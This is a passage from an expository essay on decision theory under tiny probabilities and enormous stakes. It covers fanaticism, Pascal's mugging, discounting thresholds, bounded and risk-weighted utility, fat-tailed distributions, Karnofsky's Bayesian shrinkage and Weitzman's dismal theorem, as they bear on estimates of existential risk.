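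Some of the disagreement is about when humanity would settle other stars, and evidence on that might be easier to find. Mathers has suggested at least a 25% chance that existential risk would fall below 1 in 100,000 per century after a few generations of expansion to other stars, once about 60 colonies were planning to expand further. He also sympathizes with Thorstad's view that people should eventually lose trust in estimates that repeatedly turn out to contain large errors. If the colonies were in place within five centuries, a chance of about 1 in 2,000 that the expansion happens would be enough for the safe future to match the simple model's contribution. If they took twenty centuries, the chance would need to be about 1 in 70. If they took fifty, as Thorstad's "many millennia" implies, even a certain expansion would not be enough, because humanity would first have to survive fifty centuries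 with a 20% risk in each.

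## Should very small probabilities decide anything?

Thorstad and Chappell disagreed about a credence, but Thorstad granted for the sake of argument that expected value should guide the choice. Many philosophers would reject that assumption because they think some probabilities are too small to decide anything, however much is at stake. If they are right, a danger could carry a large expected loss and still give nobody a reason to act. Thorstad's warning that repeated appeals to small credences end in a minuscule one would then matter even more.

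Fanaticism is the view that any chance of a prize, however tiny, is better than any certain benefit if the prize is large enough, with a matching claim for harms. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value is a fanatic, because a chance p of a prize U beats a certain benefit u whenever U is larger than u/p. Many people would choose a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives over saving one person for certain. Kosonen extends the series to Charity Z, which has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. It also saves ten lives in expectation, so someone who maximises expected value would let one person die to take that chance. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, treats verdicts like this as an apparent counterexample to expected value theory.

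### The mugger and the devil

In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, credits to Nick Bostrom, a stranger promises to save a huge number of lives if you give him your wallet. Chappell gave the promise a vanishingly low credence. Suppose you give it one chance in a trillion, and the wallet holds enough to save one life through a health charity. If the stranger offers to save two trillion lives, handing over the wallet saves two lives in expectation, compared with one from donating the money. If you lower your credence to one in a quadrillion, he can raise his offer to two quadrillion lives.

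Critics use the case to show that a maximiser is easy to exploit, since anyone who names a large enough number can direct her choices without offering any evidence. She can reply, without changing her decision rule, that a bigger promise is harder to believe, so her credence should fall as the offer rises.

It doesn't help with the devil at your deathbed, a case from Beckstead and Thomas (2023), *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, in which the chances are fixed. You hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by 0.1%.

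| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under 50% |
| 9,206 | 10⁹²⁰⁶ | just under 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade makes the expected number of years 9.99 times larger, and none looks foolish on its own. Someone who maximises that number therefore accepts all 50,000 and almost certainly dies that night, which does look foolish.

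Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of choice under uncertainty must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** the theory ranks some arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain above any sure thing, however good. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in its probability.
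- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof uses the devil's method. If a theory isn't timid, some larger prize always makes the next small drop in probability worth accepting. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

Harms raise the same problem. A negatively reckless person would choose many years of certain suffering over an arbitrarily small risk of sufficiently many more. A negatively timid person would turn down a deal that greatly reduced her suffering because it made that suffering slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments against timidity are, if anything, stronger for harms than for gains.

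### Ignoring improbable outcomes

The oldest way to avoid recklessness is to set a discounting threshold, treat every outcome with a probability below it as impossible, and maximise expected value over the rest. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) traces the idea to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000 because mortality tables gave roughly that chance of a healthy 56-year-old man dying within a day, a risk such a man does not fear. The Marquis de Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, and in the twentieth century the mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in a million for events on a human scale. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended discounting, Monton largely as a way to avoid fanaticism.

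Any of these thresholds lets you ignore a mugger whose promise has one chance in a trillion of being kept, but they work less well against the devil. With Buffon's threshold, you would accept 9,205 trades before refusing one, and by then your chance of surviving the night would be about 1 in 10,000. To make you stop after ten trades, the threshold would have to be about 99%, and then you would ignore nearly every risk that people take precautions against.

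The rule also depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. The owner of the million-dollar house faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire each year, which is ten times Buffon's threshold. But if she lists twenty equally likely causes of fire, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, and the rule lets her ignore them all. She gets the same result by considering one day at a time, because the daily chance is about 1 in 365,000. She would then never buy insurance, although the chance of losing the house over fifty years is about 5%.

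In some cases every outcome falls below the threshold. If a million people each hold one ticket in a lottery, each person's win is too improbable to count, even though somebody will win. Tarsney considers a fixed threshold unworkable for this reason and looks at more flexible versions, such as ignoring any outcome that is at least n times less probable than the most likely one. If n is 100 and a town has a 50% chance of a flood with 1,000 equally likely death tolls, each toll has a probability of 0.05%, a thousandth of the chance of no flood. The rule therefore ignores every toll, even though together they make up a 50% chance of disaster.

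A defender of thresholds could add up similar outcomes before applying the rule, but would then need a principle for deciding which ones to group. Adding them up over time is harder, because the later choices may not have arisen yet. Tarsney cites Lundgren and Stefánsson's argument that someone who consistently ignores small chances of catastrophe may make catastrophe nearly inevitable. If you accept a 1 in 20,000 risk of death 20,000 times, your chance of surviving is about 37%.

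### Discounting the tail

Tail discounting avoids some of these problems by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a fixed amount of probability at each end. Tarsney uses 0.01% as an example. The twenty kinds of house fire are now together at the bottom of the ranking, and their probabilities total 0.1% however the owner divides them. Ignoring the worst 0.01% leaves a 0.09% chance of fire and an expected loss of about $900, so the precaution is still justified. The mugger's promise is ignored because it lies entirely within the best 0.01%.

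Splitting a risk into short periods still defeats the rule, because a daily fire risk of 1 in 365,000 lies entirely inside the ignored tail. The weight a danger gets also depends on what other dangers exist. Suppose a measure would eliminate a 1 in 100,000 chance of something killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation. If nothing else threatens humanity, a tail discounter would give the measure no value, because the whole danger lies in the ignored tail. But if other threats already put the risk of extinction at 1%, they fill the ignored tail by themselves, and the measure counts in full.

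In a starker example from Tarsney, the risk of extinction is 50%, and a tail discounter values any reduction in it, however small, just as an expected-value maximiser does. Tail discounting can therefore give no weight to eliminating an unlikely danger but full weight to slightly reducing a likely one.

### Putting a ceiling on value

Bounded utility limits how good or bad an outcome can be without changing the probabilities. Suppose y more years of life are worth y/(y + 100), which rises towards 1 without reaching it. The devil's first five trades raise your expected utility from about 0.01 to 0.994. The sixth would lower it slightly, so you stop with a 99.5% chance of living another 100,000 years, which seems far more sensible than stopping at the 9,205th trade.

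The ceiling is harder to accept when outcomes affect many people. Baker quotes Monton's objection that one can always consider "more sweet little orphans", whose well-being matters as much as that of those already considered. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on badness, because extra years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

To see how such a limit could affect judgments about deaths, suppose a similar formula gives the badness of d deaths as d/(d + 1,000,000). A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people is then about as bad as killing 10,100 people for certain, although the expected number of deaths is 80 million. Raising the limit would bring these two figures closer together, but Kosonen notes that with a very high limit the verdicts can seem fanatical again.

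### Why risk aversion can favour the unlikely disaster

People who dislike gambling on tiny chances might describe themselves as risk-averse. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of risk aversion, called risk-weighted expected utility, that does not require the value of money or lives to diminish. Where there are two outcomes, it starts from the worse one, with value w, and adds the possible improvement to the better one, with value b:

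risk-weighted value = w + r(q) × (b − w).

Here q is the probability of the better outcome, and r converts that probability into a weight. If r(q) equals q, the result is ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person gives the improvement less weight than its probability, for example by using r(q) = q².

With that function, the 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is worth 0.01² × 1,000 = 0.1 lives, so she saves one person for certain instead. For the homeowner, though, the better outcome is that the house survives, which has a probability of 0.999 and so gets a weight of 0.999² = 0.998001. Going uninsured is then as bad as losing $1,999 for certain, about twice the expected loss of $1,000. She would therefore buy the $1,100 policy even if every dollar mattered equally to her.

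This function reduces the weight of a small chance p of a prize to p² and raises the weight of a small chance p of a disaster to nearly 2p. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century and survival is the better outcome, a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth 1.6 times as much to someone who uses this function as to a risk-neutral maximiser.

The answer changes if she is averse to wasting her own effort and applies the formula to the difference she makes rather than to how the world turns out. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster then counts as a one-in-a-million chance of a gain, and its weight falls to one in a trillion. Buchak's theory also does not rule out fanaticism. The weight p² is never zero, so a large enough gain still outweighs any sure benefit. Baker thinks the theory has serious difficulty with fanaticism.

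### The defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts a verdict most people find absurd, that a tiny chance of a large enough payoff can be better than a certain good. In his example, Dyson's Wager, you have $2,000 to donate to one of two charities. One would certainly save a life. The other funds speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and that research has a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Expected value favours the research, and would also favour it for a large enough finite number of lives. Wilkinson argues that refusing all such gambles has worse implications than accepting them.

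One consequence, as the deathbed example showed, is that you have to give up either transitivity or a weak principle about trading probability for value. An Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper gives a version where each step makes success only about one in a million less likely.

If you ignore very small probabilities, you must also either judge structurally identical pairs of gambles inconsistently or let tiny differences in probability decide what you do. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a 1 in 9,999 chance can outweigh anything if the prize is large enough, while a 1 in 10,001 chance is worth nothing. According to a summary from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, decision-makers would therefore sometimes need arbitrarily precise probability estimates.

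A third problem is that your choices may have to depend on distant events you cannot affect. Kosonen explains the reasoning with a planet 500 light years away. In a simplified version, the number of happy lives there is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999,999. You can add one life on Earth for certain, which makes the total equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000,000. Or you can take a gamble that adds a million lives only if the distant planet has none, which turns a total of 0 into 1,000,000 and leaves the other totals unchanged. The two options give the same chances of every total.

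If only the total matters, the sure life and the one-in-a-million gamble are therefore equally good, and a slightly better chance of winning would make the gamble preferable. The argument does not assume that options should be ranked by expected value. You can still prefer the sure life when you consider Earth alone, but then your uncertainty about a planet you can't influence changes what you should do. A related fourth cost is that you may have to make a judgement you know you would reject if you learned more.

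Fanatics also face difficulties, as the St Petersburg game shows. In this game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and n flips yield 2ⁿ happy lives. Every possible number of flips adds one life to the expected total, so the expectation is infinite, although each result is finite. A fanatic therefore prefers a ticket for this game to any result it could produce. Suppose she instead holds a ticket for a better game, which always yields one extra life. Once she sees her result, she will pay $100 to exchange it for a ticket to the ordinary game. If she foresees this, she will pay $50 in advance to be barred from the exchange, even though she could have kept her ticket for nothing.

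Kosonen regards the dispute as unresolved. The idea that distant events are irrelevant also leads to contradictions when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes, but it is debatable how much we can learn about finite gambles from infinite ones.

### How far can anyone reject fanaticism?

Voters and people who work to prevent extinction rarely choose between a certainty and a long shot. A candidate already has some chance of winning, and one more vote raises it slightly. Tarsney therefore considers a broader form of anti-fanaticism. It requires that some sure improvement always be preferable to some tiny shift of probability from a worse outcome to a better one, whatever those two outcomes are. He proves that this requirement conflicts with three principles:

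- Every outcome could be better.
- Given a choice between two certain outcomes, a rational person prefers the better one.
- A rational person's preferences do not run in a circle.

A small table shows how the proof works. The three states are equally likely, and for illustration, one in three counts as a tiny probability. Each entry is the number of improvements an option provides over some starting point.

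| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each move down the table adds one improvement in every state but takes four away in one of them. Someone who always puts the sure improvement first prefers B to A, C to B and D to C. But D is worse than A in every state, so she also prefers A to D, and her preferences form a cycle. If the tiny probability is one in a million, the table needs a million states and a million moves, but the preferences still form a cycle. A matching proof for harms replaces the first principle with the claim that every outcome could be worse.

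Tarsney thinks the least implausible way out is to drop the ban on circular preferences. Someone who ignores differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵ need never go round a circle of fewer than 10¹⁵ trades, which is more than anyone is likely to be offered. He still thinks the ban is too much to give up.

Tail discounting and standard bounded utility satisfy all three principles, so both must sometimes favour a tiny shift in probability. Under bounded utility, this can happen when extinction is unlikely and the future will probably be close to the upper bound on utility. Saving a life then adds almost no utility in the likely case, so even a minute cut in the risk of extinction can be worth more. Tarsney recommends a middle position in which people may lack a settled preference between a safe benefit and an extreme long shot.

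### One in a hundred and one in a million

These disputes affect Chappell's argument only if it relies on small enough probabilities. His example was a credence of 1%, and Ord and colleagues arrived at one in a million after allowing for a hidden flaw in a safety calculation.

| Proposed or illustrative cut-off | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | counts | ignored |
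| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | counts | ignored |
| Borel, 1 in a million | counts | borderline |
| Tail discounting, 1 in 10,000 at each end | counts, nearly in full | ignored |
| Tarsney's example of a very low cut-off, 1 in 10¹⁵ | counts | counts |

A 1% probability is a hundred times the highest cut-off in the table, so someone who accepts any of these cut-offs can still accept Chappell's argument at that credence. At one in a million, whether they can accept it depends on the cut-off. The combination of assumptions in Thornley's example has a probability of one in a trillion, so it counts only under the last cut-off in the table. At 1%, bounded utility is a more serious challenge than a cut-off, because a low enough ceiling on utility keeps the stakes from reaching the 99-fold gap that Chappell's argument needs.

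People also act on small probabilities all the time without seeming fanatical. Homeowners insure against a 1 in 1,000 loss. Pilots practise for engine failures that most of them will never experience. Many people vote partly for the good of the country, although in Schwitzgebel's example a single vote has about a one-in-ten-million chance of being decisive, which Buffon, Condorcet and Borel would all have treated as zero. If the better government would be worth $100 to each of 20 million people, that vote has an expected value of $200.

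The mugger's promise may be suspicious more because it lacks evidence than because its probability is tiny. Engineers can estimate the chance of an engine failure from millions of hours of flight, whereas the mugger's one in a trillion could be wrong by any factor. Philosophers often use "Pascalian" for tiny probabilities of vast payoffs, but most small probabilities in ordinary life have modest stakes and some evidence behind them. A one-in-a-million chance of a collider disaster falls between the mugger's promise and the engine failure, since physicists have studied the mechanism but nobody can measure the chance that their argument is wrong.

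### The difference one person makes

A sceptic can reply that these comparisons use the wrong probability. The risk of extinction may be 1% or 20%, but the chance that a particular donor prevents it is far smaller. Greaves and MacAskill suggested a chance of at least 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion, or about 1 in 100 million for each $1 million if the effect is proportional to spending. Tarsney's deliberately unfavourable estimate for $1 million of research was 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both figures for $1 million fall below Borel's threshold, and the second is only twenty times the very low cut-off of 10⁻¹⁵.

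Tarsney answers that people should care about how things turn out, not about the difference they themselves make. On that view, the donor faces a substantial risk of extinction that she can make slightly smaller, so a threshold for outcomes doesn't apply. A threshold for differences would apply, but that kind of rule leads to his circle, and it also fails when many people follow it. If a million donors could each reduce the risk by one in 100 million, together they could reduce it by one percentage point, but none of that reduction would happen if each dismissed her own contribution.

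Even people who don't maximise expected value may often have to choose as if they did. In the distant-planet example, the sure life and the gamble had the same chances of every result because the total was so uncertain. Kosonen describes a more general result from Tarsney. With enough background uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value is at least as likely as its rival to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some. People can prefer such an option without being fanatics. But the result holds less readily for tiny chances of vast value, and Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, concludes that people may still refuse sufficiently extreme gambles.

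## Does probability fall faster than stakes rise?

As a gamble becomes more extreme, its payoff grows and its probability shrinks, and whether its expected value rises or falls depends on which changes faster. Schwitzgebel believes that a donor's chance of bringing about a vast benefit shrinks much faster than the benefit grows. The same comparison determines how much of an expected loss comes from rare, extreme outcomes. A loss ten times as large as another adds twice as much to the total if it is a fifth as likely, but only a hundredth as much if it is a thousandth as likely.

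Chappell's high-stakes model has a credence of only 1%, but it dominates the average because he supposes that its probability has fallen by a factor of 100 while its stakes have risen by far more. Some statisticians and philosophers think speculative claims rarely fit this pattern. But the economist Martin Weitzman argued that limited evidence makes the pattern hard to avoid for some disasters.

### How much of the average lies in the tail

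The Pareto distribution, a common model of wealth, makes the comparison exact. If a loss X is never smaller than some minimum m, then for any larger amount x

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α.

The exponent α sets how quickly the tail thins. Making x ten times larger divides the probability of exceeding it by 10^α. If α is greater than 1, the mean is αm/(α − 1), and the worst fraction q of outcomes contributes q^(1 − 1/α) of it. Otherwise, the mean is infinite.

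| Exponent α | Fall in probability when the loss grows tenfold | Share of the mean from the worst 1% | Share from the worst one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 13-fold | 66% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 32-fold | 22% | 1% |
| 2 | 100-fold | 10% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,000-fold | 5% | 0.01% |

An analyst who ignores the worst 1% of outcomes as too unlikely to matter leaves out two-thirds of the expected loss when the exponent is 1.1, but only a twentieth when it is 3.

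At an exponent of 1.1, probability falls only slightly faster than the loss grows. Each tenfold range of losses adds about 21% less to the mean than the range below it, so ranges far out in the tail still add up to a large amount. At an exponent of exactly 1, every range adds the same amount, and below 1, each adds more than the one before. The tail is negligible only if probability falls much faster than stakes rise.

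The essay *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* compares several other distributions. Adding many independent factors gives a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose extremes contribute little to the mean. Multiplying them gives a lognormal distribution, where the extremes' contribution depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. The worst 1% of outcomes contributes 9% of the mean when σ is 1, 37% when it is 2 and 75% when it is 3. Ten independent factors, each typically uncertain by a factor of 1.9, are enough to give a σ of 2.

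The essay favours a lognormal model of future suffering but does not specify σ. It notes that researchers have fitted Pareto distributions to war deaths and other heavy-tailed distributions to natural disasters. But people do not usually plan their lives around the worst conceivable earthquake, and the essay recommends spending a significant fraction, but not all, of resources on worst cases.

### Shrinking a rough estimate

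In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a statistical reason for doubting large speculative estimates. He was responding to donors who multiplied several rough guesses and took the product as a charity's expected value. Some had told GiveWell that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because almost any chance of success would be enough.

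Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate accounted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to every beer, each at the site's average score of 3.66. Under that rule, three five-star reviews give a rating of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

Karnofsky proposed a similar correction for charities. A donor starts with a prior, a distribution of how much good she would expect an action to do before seeing any estimate of it. Suppose the prior is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. She then sees an estimate X, whose error is also normal, with standard deviation s. By Bayes's rule, her expectation should become

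adjusted value = (μ/σ² + X/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²).

The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the original estimate, with less weight on the less certain figure. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the adjusted estimate is X/(1 + s²), where X is the original estimate and s is the standard deviation of its error. An estimate of 10 then becomes 9.9 if s is 0.1, 5 if s is 1, and 0.1 if s is 10.

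In extravagant claims, the error is usually about as large as the claim. Setting s equal to X gives X/(X² + 1), so an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 is worth 1,000/1,000,001, or about 0.001. The next table compares this with a rule that Karnofsky rejects, which assigns a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless and a 0.01% chance that it is right.

| Estimate and its error | Adjusted value | Value at a 0.01% chance of being right |
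|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |

Karnofsky's formula lowers the value of a claim as the claim gets bigger, while the rule he rejected always raises it. He made the same complaint about Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, who had tested their own paper by supposing a 90% chance that it was wrong. He thought such a flat discount sounds cautious but ignores how far the claim is from anything the prior makes likely.

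A large estimate needs less downward adjustment when the evidence for it is better. Averaging a hundred independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, reduces the error to 1 and raises the adjusted value from 0.1 to 5. Karnofsky therefore puts more weight on conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of argument.

### What the prior assumes

Toby Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates. Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. But he thought neither a normal nor a lognormal distribution was correct for the mugger's promise or for the risks in his own paper.

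Under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a value above 1,000 is less than 1 in 10^217,000. A donor with this prior will dismiss an estimate of 1,000 unless it is extremely precise. But suppose she is only 99% confident in that prior and gives the other 1% to a prior with a standard deviation of 1,000. After seeing an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000, she should still give the wider prior about 0.9%. The adjusted value under the wider prior is 500, so her overall expectation is about 4.5, roughly 4,500 times the 0.001 she would get from the narrow prior alone.

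Even with the prior widened in this way, large enough estimates still shrink. With the same two priors, an estimate of a million with an error of a million is worth about 0.01. For ever larger claims to keep their value, the prior's tail must fall as slowly as a Pareto distribution's, and the donor would have to justify believing in such a prior.

Past experience may not settle how wide the prior should be. Another commenter, David Barry, considered an estimate that one kind of charity saves a life for $100, and supposed this would put it among the best 5%. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical charity saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of 10, a typical charity saves a life for $260.

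Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, used fat-tailed distributions and reached similar conclusions. But he worked with medians, because very fat tails gave means he considered unrealistically high. He thought his points also held for means, though he had not constructed an example. The main question therefore remains open, since a tail can dominate the mean without changing the median.

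Karnofsky's method also combines models differently from Chappell's. Suppose one model values an action at 0, with an error of 1, and another values it at 1,000, with an error of 1,000. Chappell would average them by credence, which yields 10 if the second model gets 1%. Karnofsky, in the simplest case, would weight each by its precision, which yields 0.001. Precision weights suit noisy measurements of the same thing, such as readings from two thermometers. Chappell's average fits the dispute about extinction better, because a constant risk and a risk that soon falls are rival accounts and only one can be right, but someone still needs good grounds for the 1%.

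Karnofsky objects to relying on small probabilities that people have no reliable basis for. Someone who cannot judge a claim may feel that any probability below one in a million would be overconfident. If the claim is that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives, she then concludes that it saves at least 10⁴⁴ in expectation, and goes from being confused to being nearly certain that the donation is overwhelmingly valuable. Karnofsky does accept small probabilities when they are reliable, and says he would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N was.

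### Picking the highest estimate

Estimates can mislead even when each is as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose a donor compares 100 charities that all do 1 unit of good per dollar. Fifty have been studied closely, and their estimates are typically off by 0.1. Estimates for the other fifty are typically off by 2. The highest estimate will be about 1.2 among the well-studied charities and about 5.5 among the others. A donor who picks the charity with the highest estimate will therefore expect about 5.5 units of good per dollar but get 1.

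The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that the conditions for it are present when philanthropists compare funding opportunities, even informally. It treats Karnofsky's adjustment as a proposed solution, although his post never mentions the curse directly. In the example, a donor who knew that charities hardly differ would shrink every estimate back to about 1.

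The curse matters to anyone who searches a long list of speculative dangers for the one with the highest expected loss, because rough estimates that are too high tend to come out on top. It does not show how large the error is in any particular case, and it does not affect an estimate that someone made for another reason and never compared with others.

### Weights chosen without regard to stakes

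Vasco Grilo, who debated Chappell in the comments on Thorstad's post, thinks people make a similar mistake when they assign credences to models. He accepts Chappell's arithmetic but says it assumes what needs proving. High-stakes models matter most if they supply most of the expected value, and whether they do is an empirical question.

Grilo observes that people rarely give any model on their list less than a tenth of an equal share of the weight. With five models, each then gets at least 2%, and a model with astronomical stakes will dominate the expected value regardless of its content. He thinks people respond to the size of the stakes but overlook that stakes so large imply a tiny weight.

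His example is a survey that asks seven-year-olds for the exponent in the law of gravity. The correct answer is −2, because the force falls with the square of distance. Suppose 60% of them choose −2, 20% choose −20 and 20% choose −200. The average answer is −45.2. If only 3.3% choose each wrong answer, which might seem a modest allowance for error, the average is −9.2, still far from −2.

The children's weights are bad because physicists have overwhelming evidence against −20 and −200. Nobody has comparable evidence against a long future for humanity. The example shows that a guessed weight of a few per cent can ruin an average, but it doesn't show that the right weight for a high-stakes model is close to zero.

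Grilo also points out that whenever a distribution has a finite mean, the product of value and probability density eventually falls towards zero. But this also holds for the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, where the worst 1% of outcomes accounts for 66% of the mean.

Grilo gives a stronger version for actions that reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose the change an action makes to the probability density of a future worth v lives shrinks as e^(−v). At his estimate of the future's expected value, 1.4 × 10⁵² lives, the contribution is then smaller than 1 in 10^(10⁵¹). This result depends on measuring v in single lives, which makes the effect shrink to about a third with every extra life. If it shrank that much with every extra 10⁵² lives instead, the factor at 1.4 × 10⁵² would be e^(−1.4), or about a quarter. An exponential decline makes the largest futures negligible only if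 they are large compared with the scale of the decline, and Grilo gives no reason in this illustration for choosing a scale of one life.

Chappell saw a similarity to his own treatment of Pascal's mugger. He considers the mugger's promise less probable the more the mugger offers, but he did not apply this reasoning to the benefits of preventing extinction.

### Errors in very small probabilities

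In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) explores whether a person can protect herself by allowing for her own mistakes. The paper presents a dialogue between Pascal, who has just handed over his wallet, and his friend Arnauld. The local muggers ask Pascal how likely he thinks they are to be honest, then base their promises on his answer. The wallet is worth one day of happy life to him.

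In the first example, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ probability, but Pascal cannot tell them apart and guesses at random. Each mugger offers a reward worth 1.5 days by Pascal's estimate. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the offer is 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. Planning ahead, he knows that the average probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the offer is worth 0.75 days and he should refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the offer is 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which is worth about 7,500 days, so he should accept, even though this mugger seems less honest to him.

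Arnauld then suggests that people's errors are probably symmetrical in factors of ten, so Pascal is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low. These errors do not cancel out in an expected value, because the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly four times the middle figure. Pascal should therefore expect to overestimate.

Russell illustrates this with a prior centred on 10⁻¹⁶, with a standard deviation of two factors of ten, and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of three. He says that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, but the calculation appears to contain a slip. Combining the prior with the estimate centres the true probability on 10^(−14.8), with a variance of 2.77. The higher possible values dominate the average, so the expected probability is 3.2 factors of ten above that centre, at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹². Pascal should therefore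 raise his estimate slightly. The figure of 225 results from using the reciprocal of the variance, 0.36, instead of the variance. Pascal should still discount an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰, but by a factor of about 9, not the 5,000 that Russell gives.

His main conclusions still hold and become harder to avoid. Any discount is finite, so a mugger can always promise enough to outweigh it. A surprisingly low probability estimate should also go up. When someone's uncertainty about a tiny probability spans many factors of ten, the highest values account for most of its average, just as the worst losses account for most of the mean in a fat-tailed distribution.

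### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, derived a theorem about how uncertainty about a model affects the tail of the probability distribution. Economists often assume they know how widely future living standards might vary. Weitzman asked what happens if they have to estimate this from limited data. His argument has five steps.

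1. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and let Y be its natural logarithm. A catastrophe makes Y very negative.
2. Suppose Y is normally distributed with a known mean μ and an unknown standard deviation s. Analysts have n observations from which to estimate s.
3. The data leave many values of s possible. Averaging over them turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose density is proportional to [1 + (y − μ)²/(nν)]^(−(n+1)/2), where ν is the variance in the data. Far from the mean, this falls only as a power of the distance.
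4. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people. Weitzman uses the standard formula C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. In terms of Y this is e^(−ηY), which grows exponentially as Y falls.
5. The expected value of an extra unit multiplies the density by e^(−ηY) and adds up over all outcomes. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the total is infinite for every finite n.

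If analysts have ten observations with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and η is 2, the Student-t density falls about 1,400-fold between Y = −10 and Y = −20. Over the same range, the value of an extra unit rises about 485 million-fold. If the analysts knew that s was 1, the density would fall by a factor of about 10⁶⁵ over that range, and the total would be finite.

The infinite quantity in Weitzman's theorem is the amount people today should be willing to give up to guarantee one more unit of future consumption. If η is greater than 1, the expected loss of utility is infinite too. Weitzman does not think people should give up an infinite amount. He sets a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people die, and links it to the value they place on survival. If that value is 100 times annual consumption and η is 2, D is about 1% of today's consumption. Under the theorem, the amount people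 should be willing to give up then grows without limit as the value of survival rises and D approaches zero.

If D is fixed, enough observations make the catastrophe too unlikely to matter. But however many observations we have, the catastrophe matters more than everything else if D is low enough. Weitzman's explanation is that extreme events are rare by definition, so a sample contains few or none of them.

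Weitzman's conclusion also depends on a prior for s whose tail falls as a power of s. In a footnote he concedes that a prior falling faster than any power would make the limit finite, though still highly sensitive to the details of the prior. Karnofsky's conclusion depends on the opposite choice, a normal prior, which gives enormous values almost no weight. When data are scarce, the prior largely determines how much extreme values count.

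### The upper tail of climate sensitivity

Weitzman's main case was climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average global temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, and said it could not exclude substantially higher values. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman averaged 22 studies the panel had cited and took them to imply about a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C.

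The upper tail is long partly because warming feeds on itself. Without feedbacks, a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause about 1.2°C of warming. If g is the strength of the feedbacks, then

sensitivity = 1.2/(1 − g).

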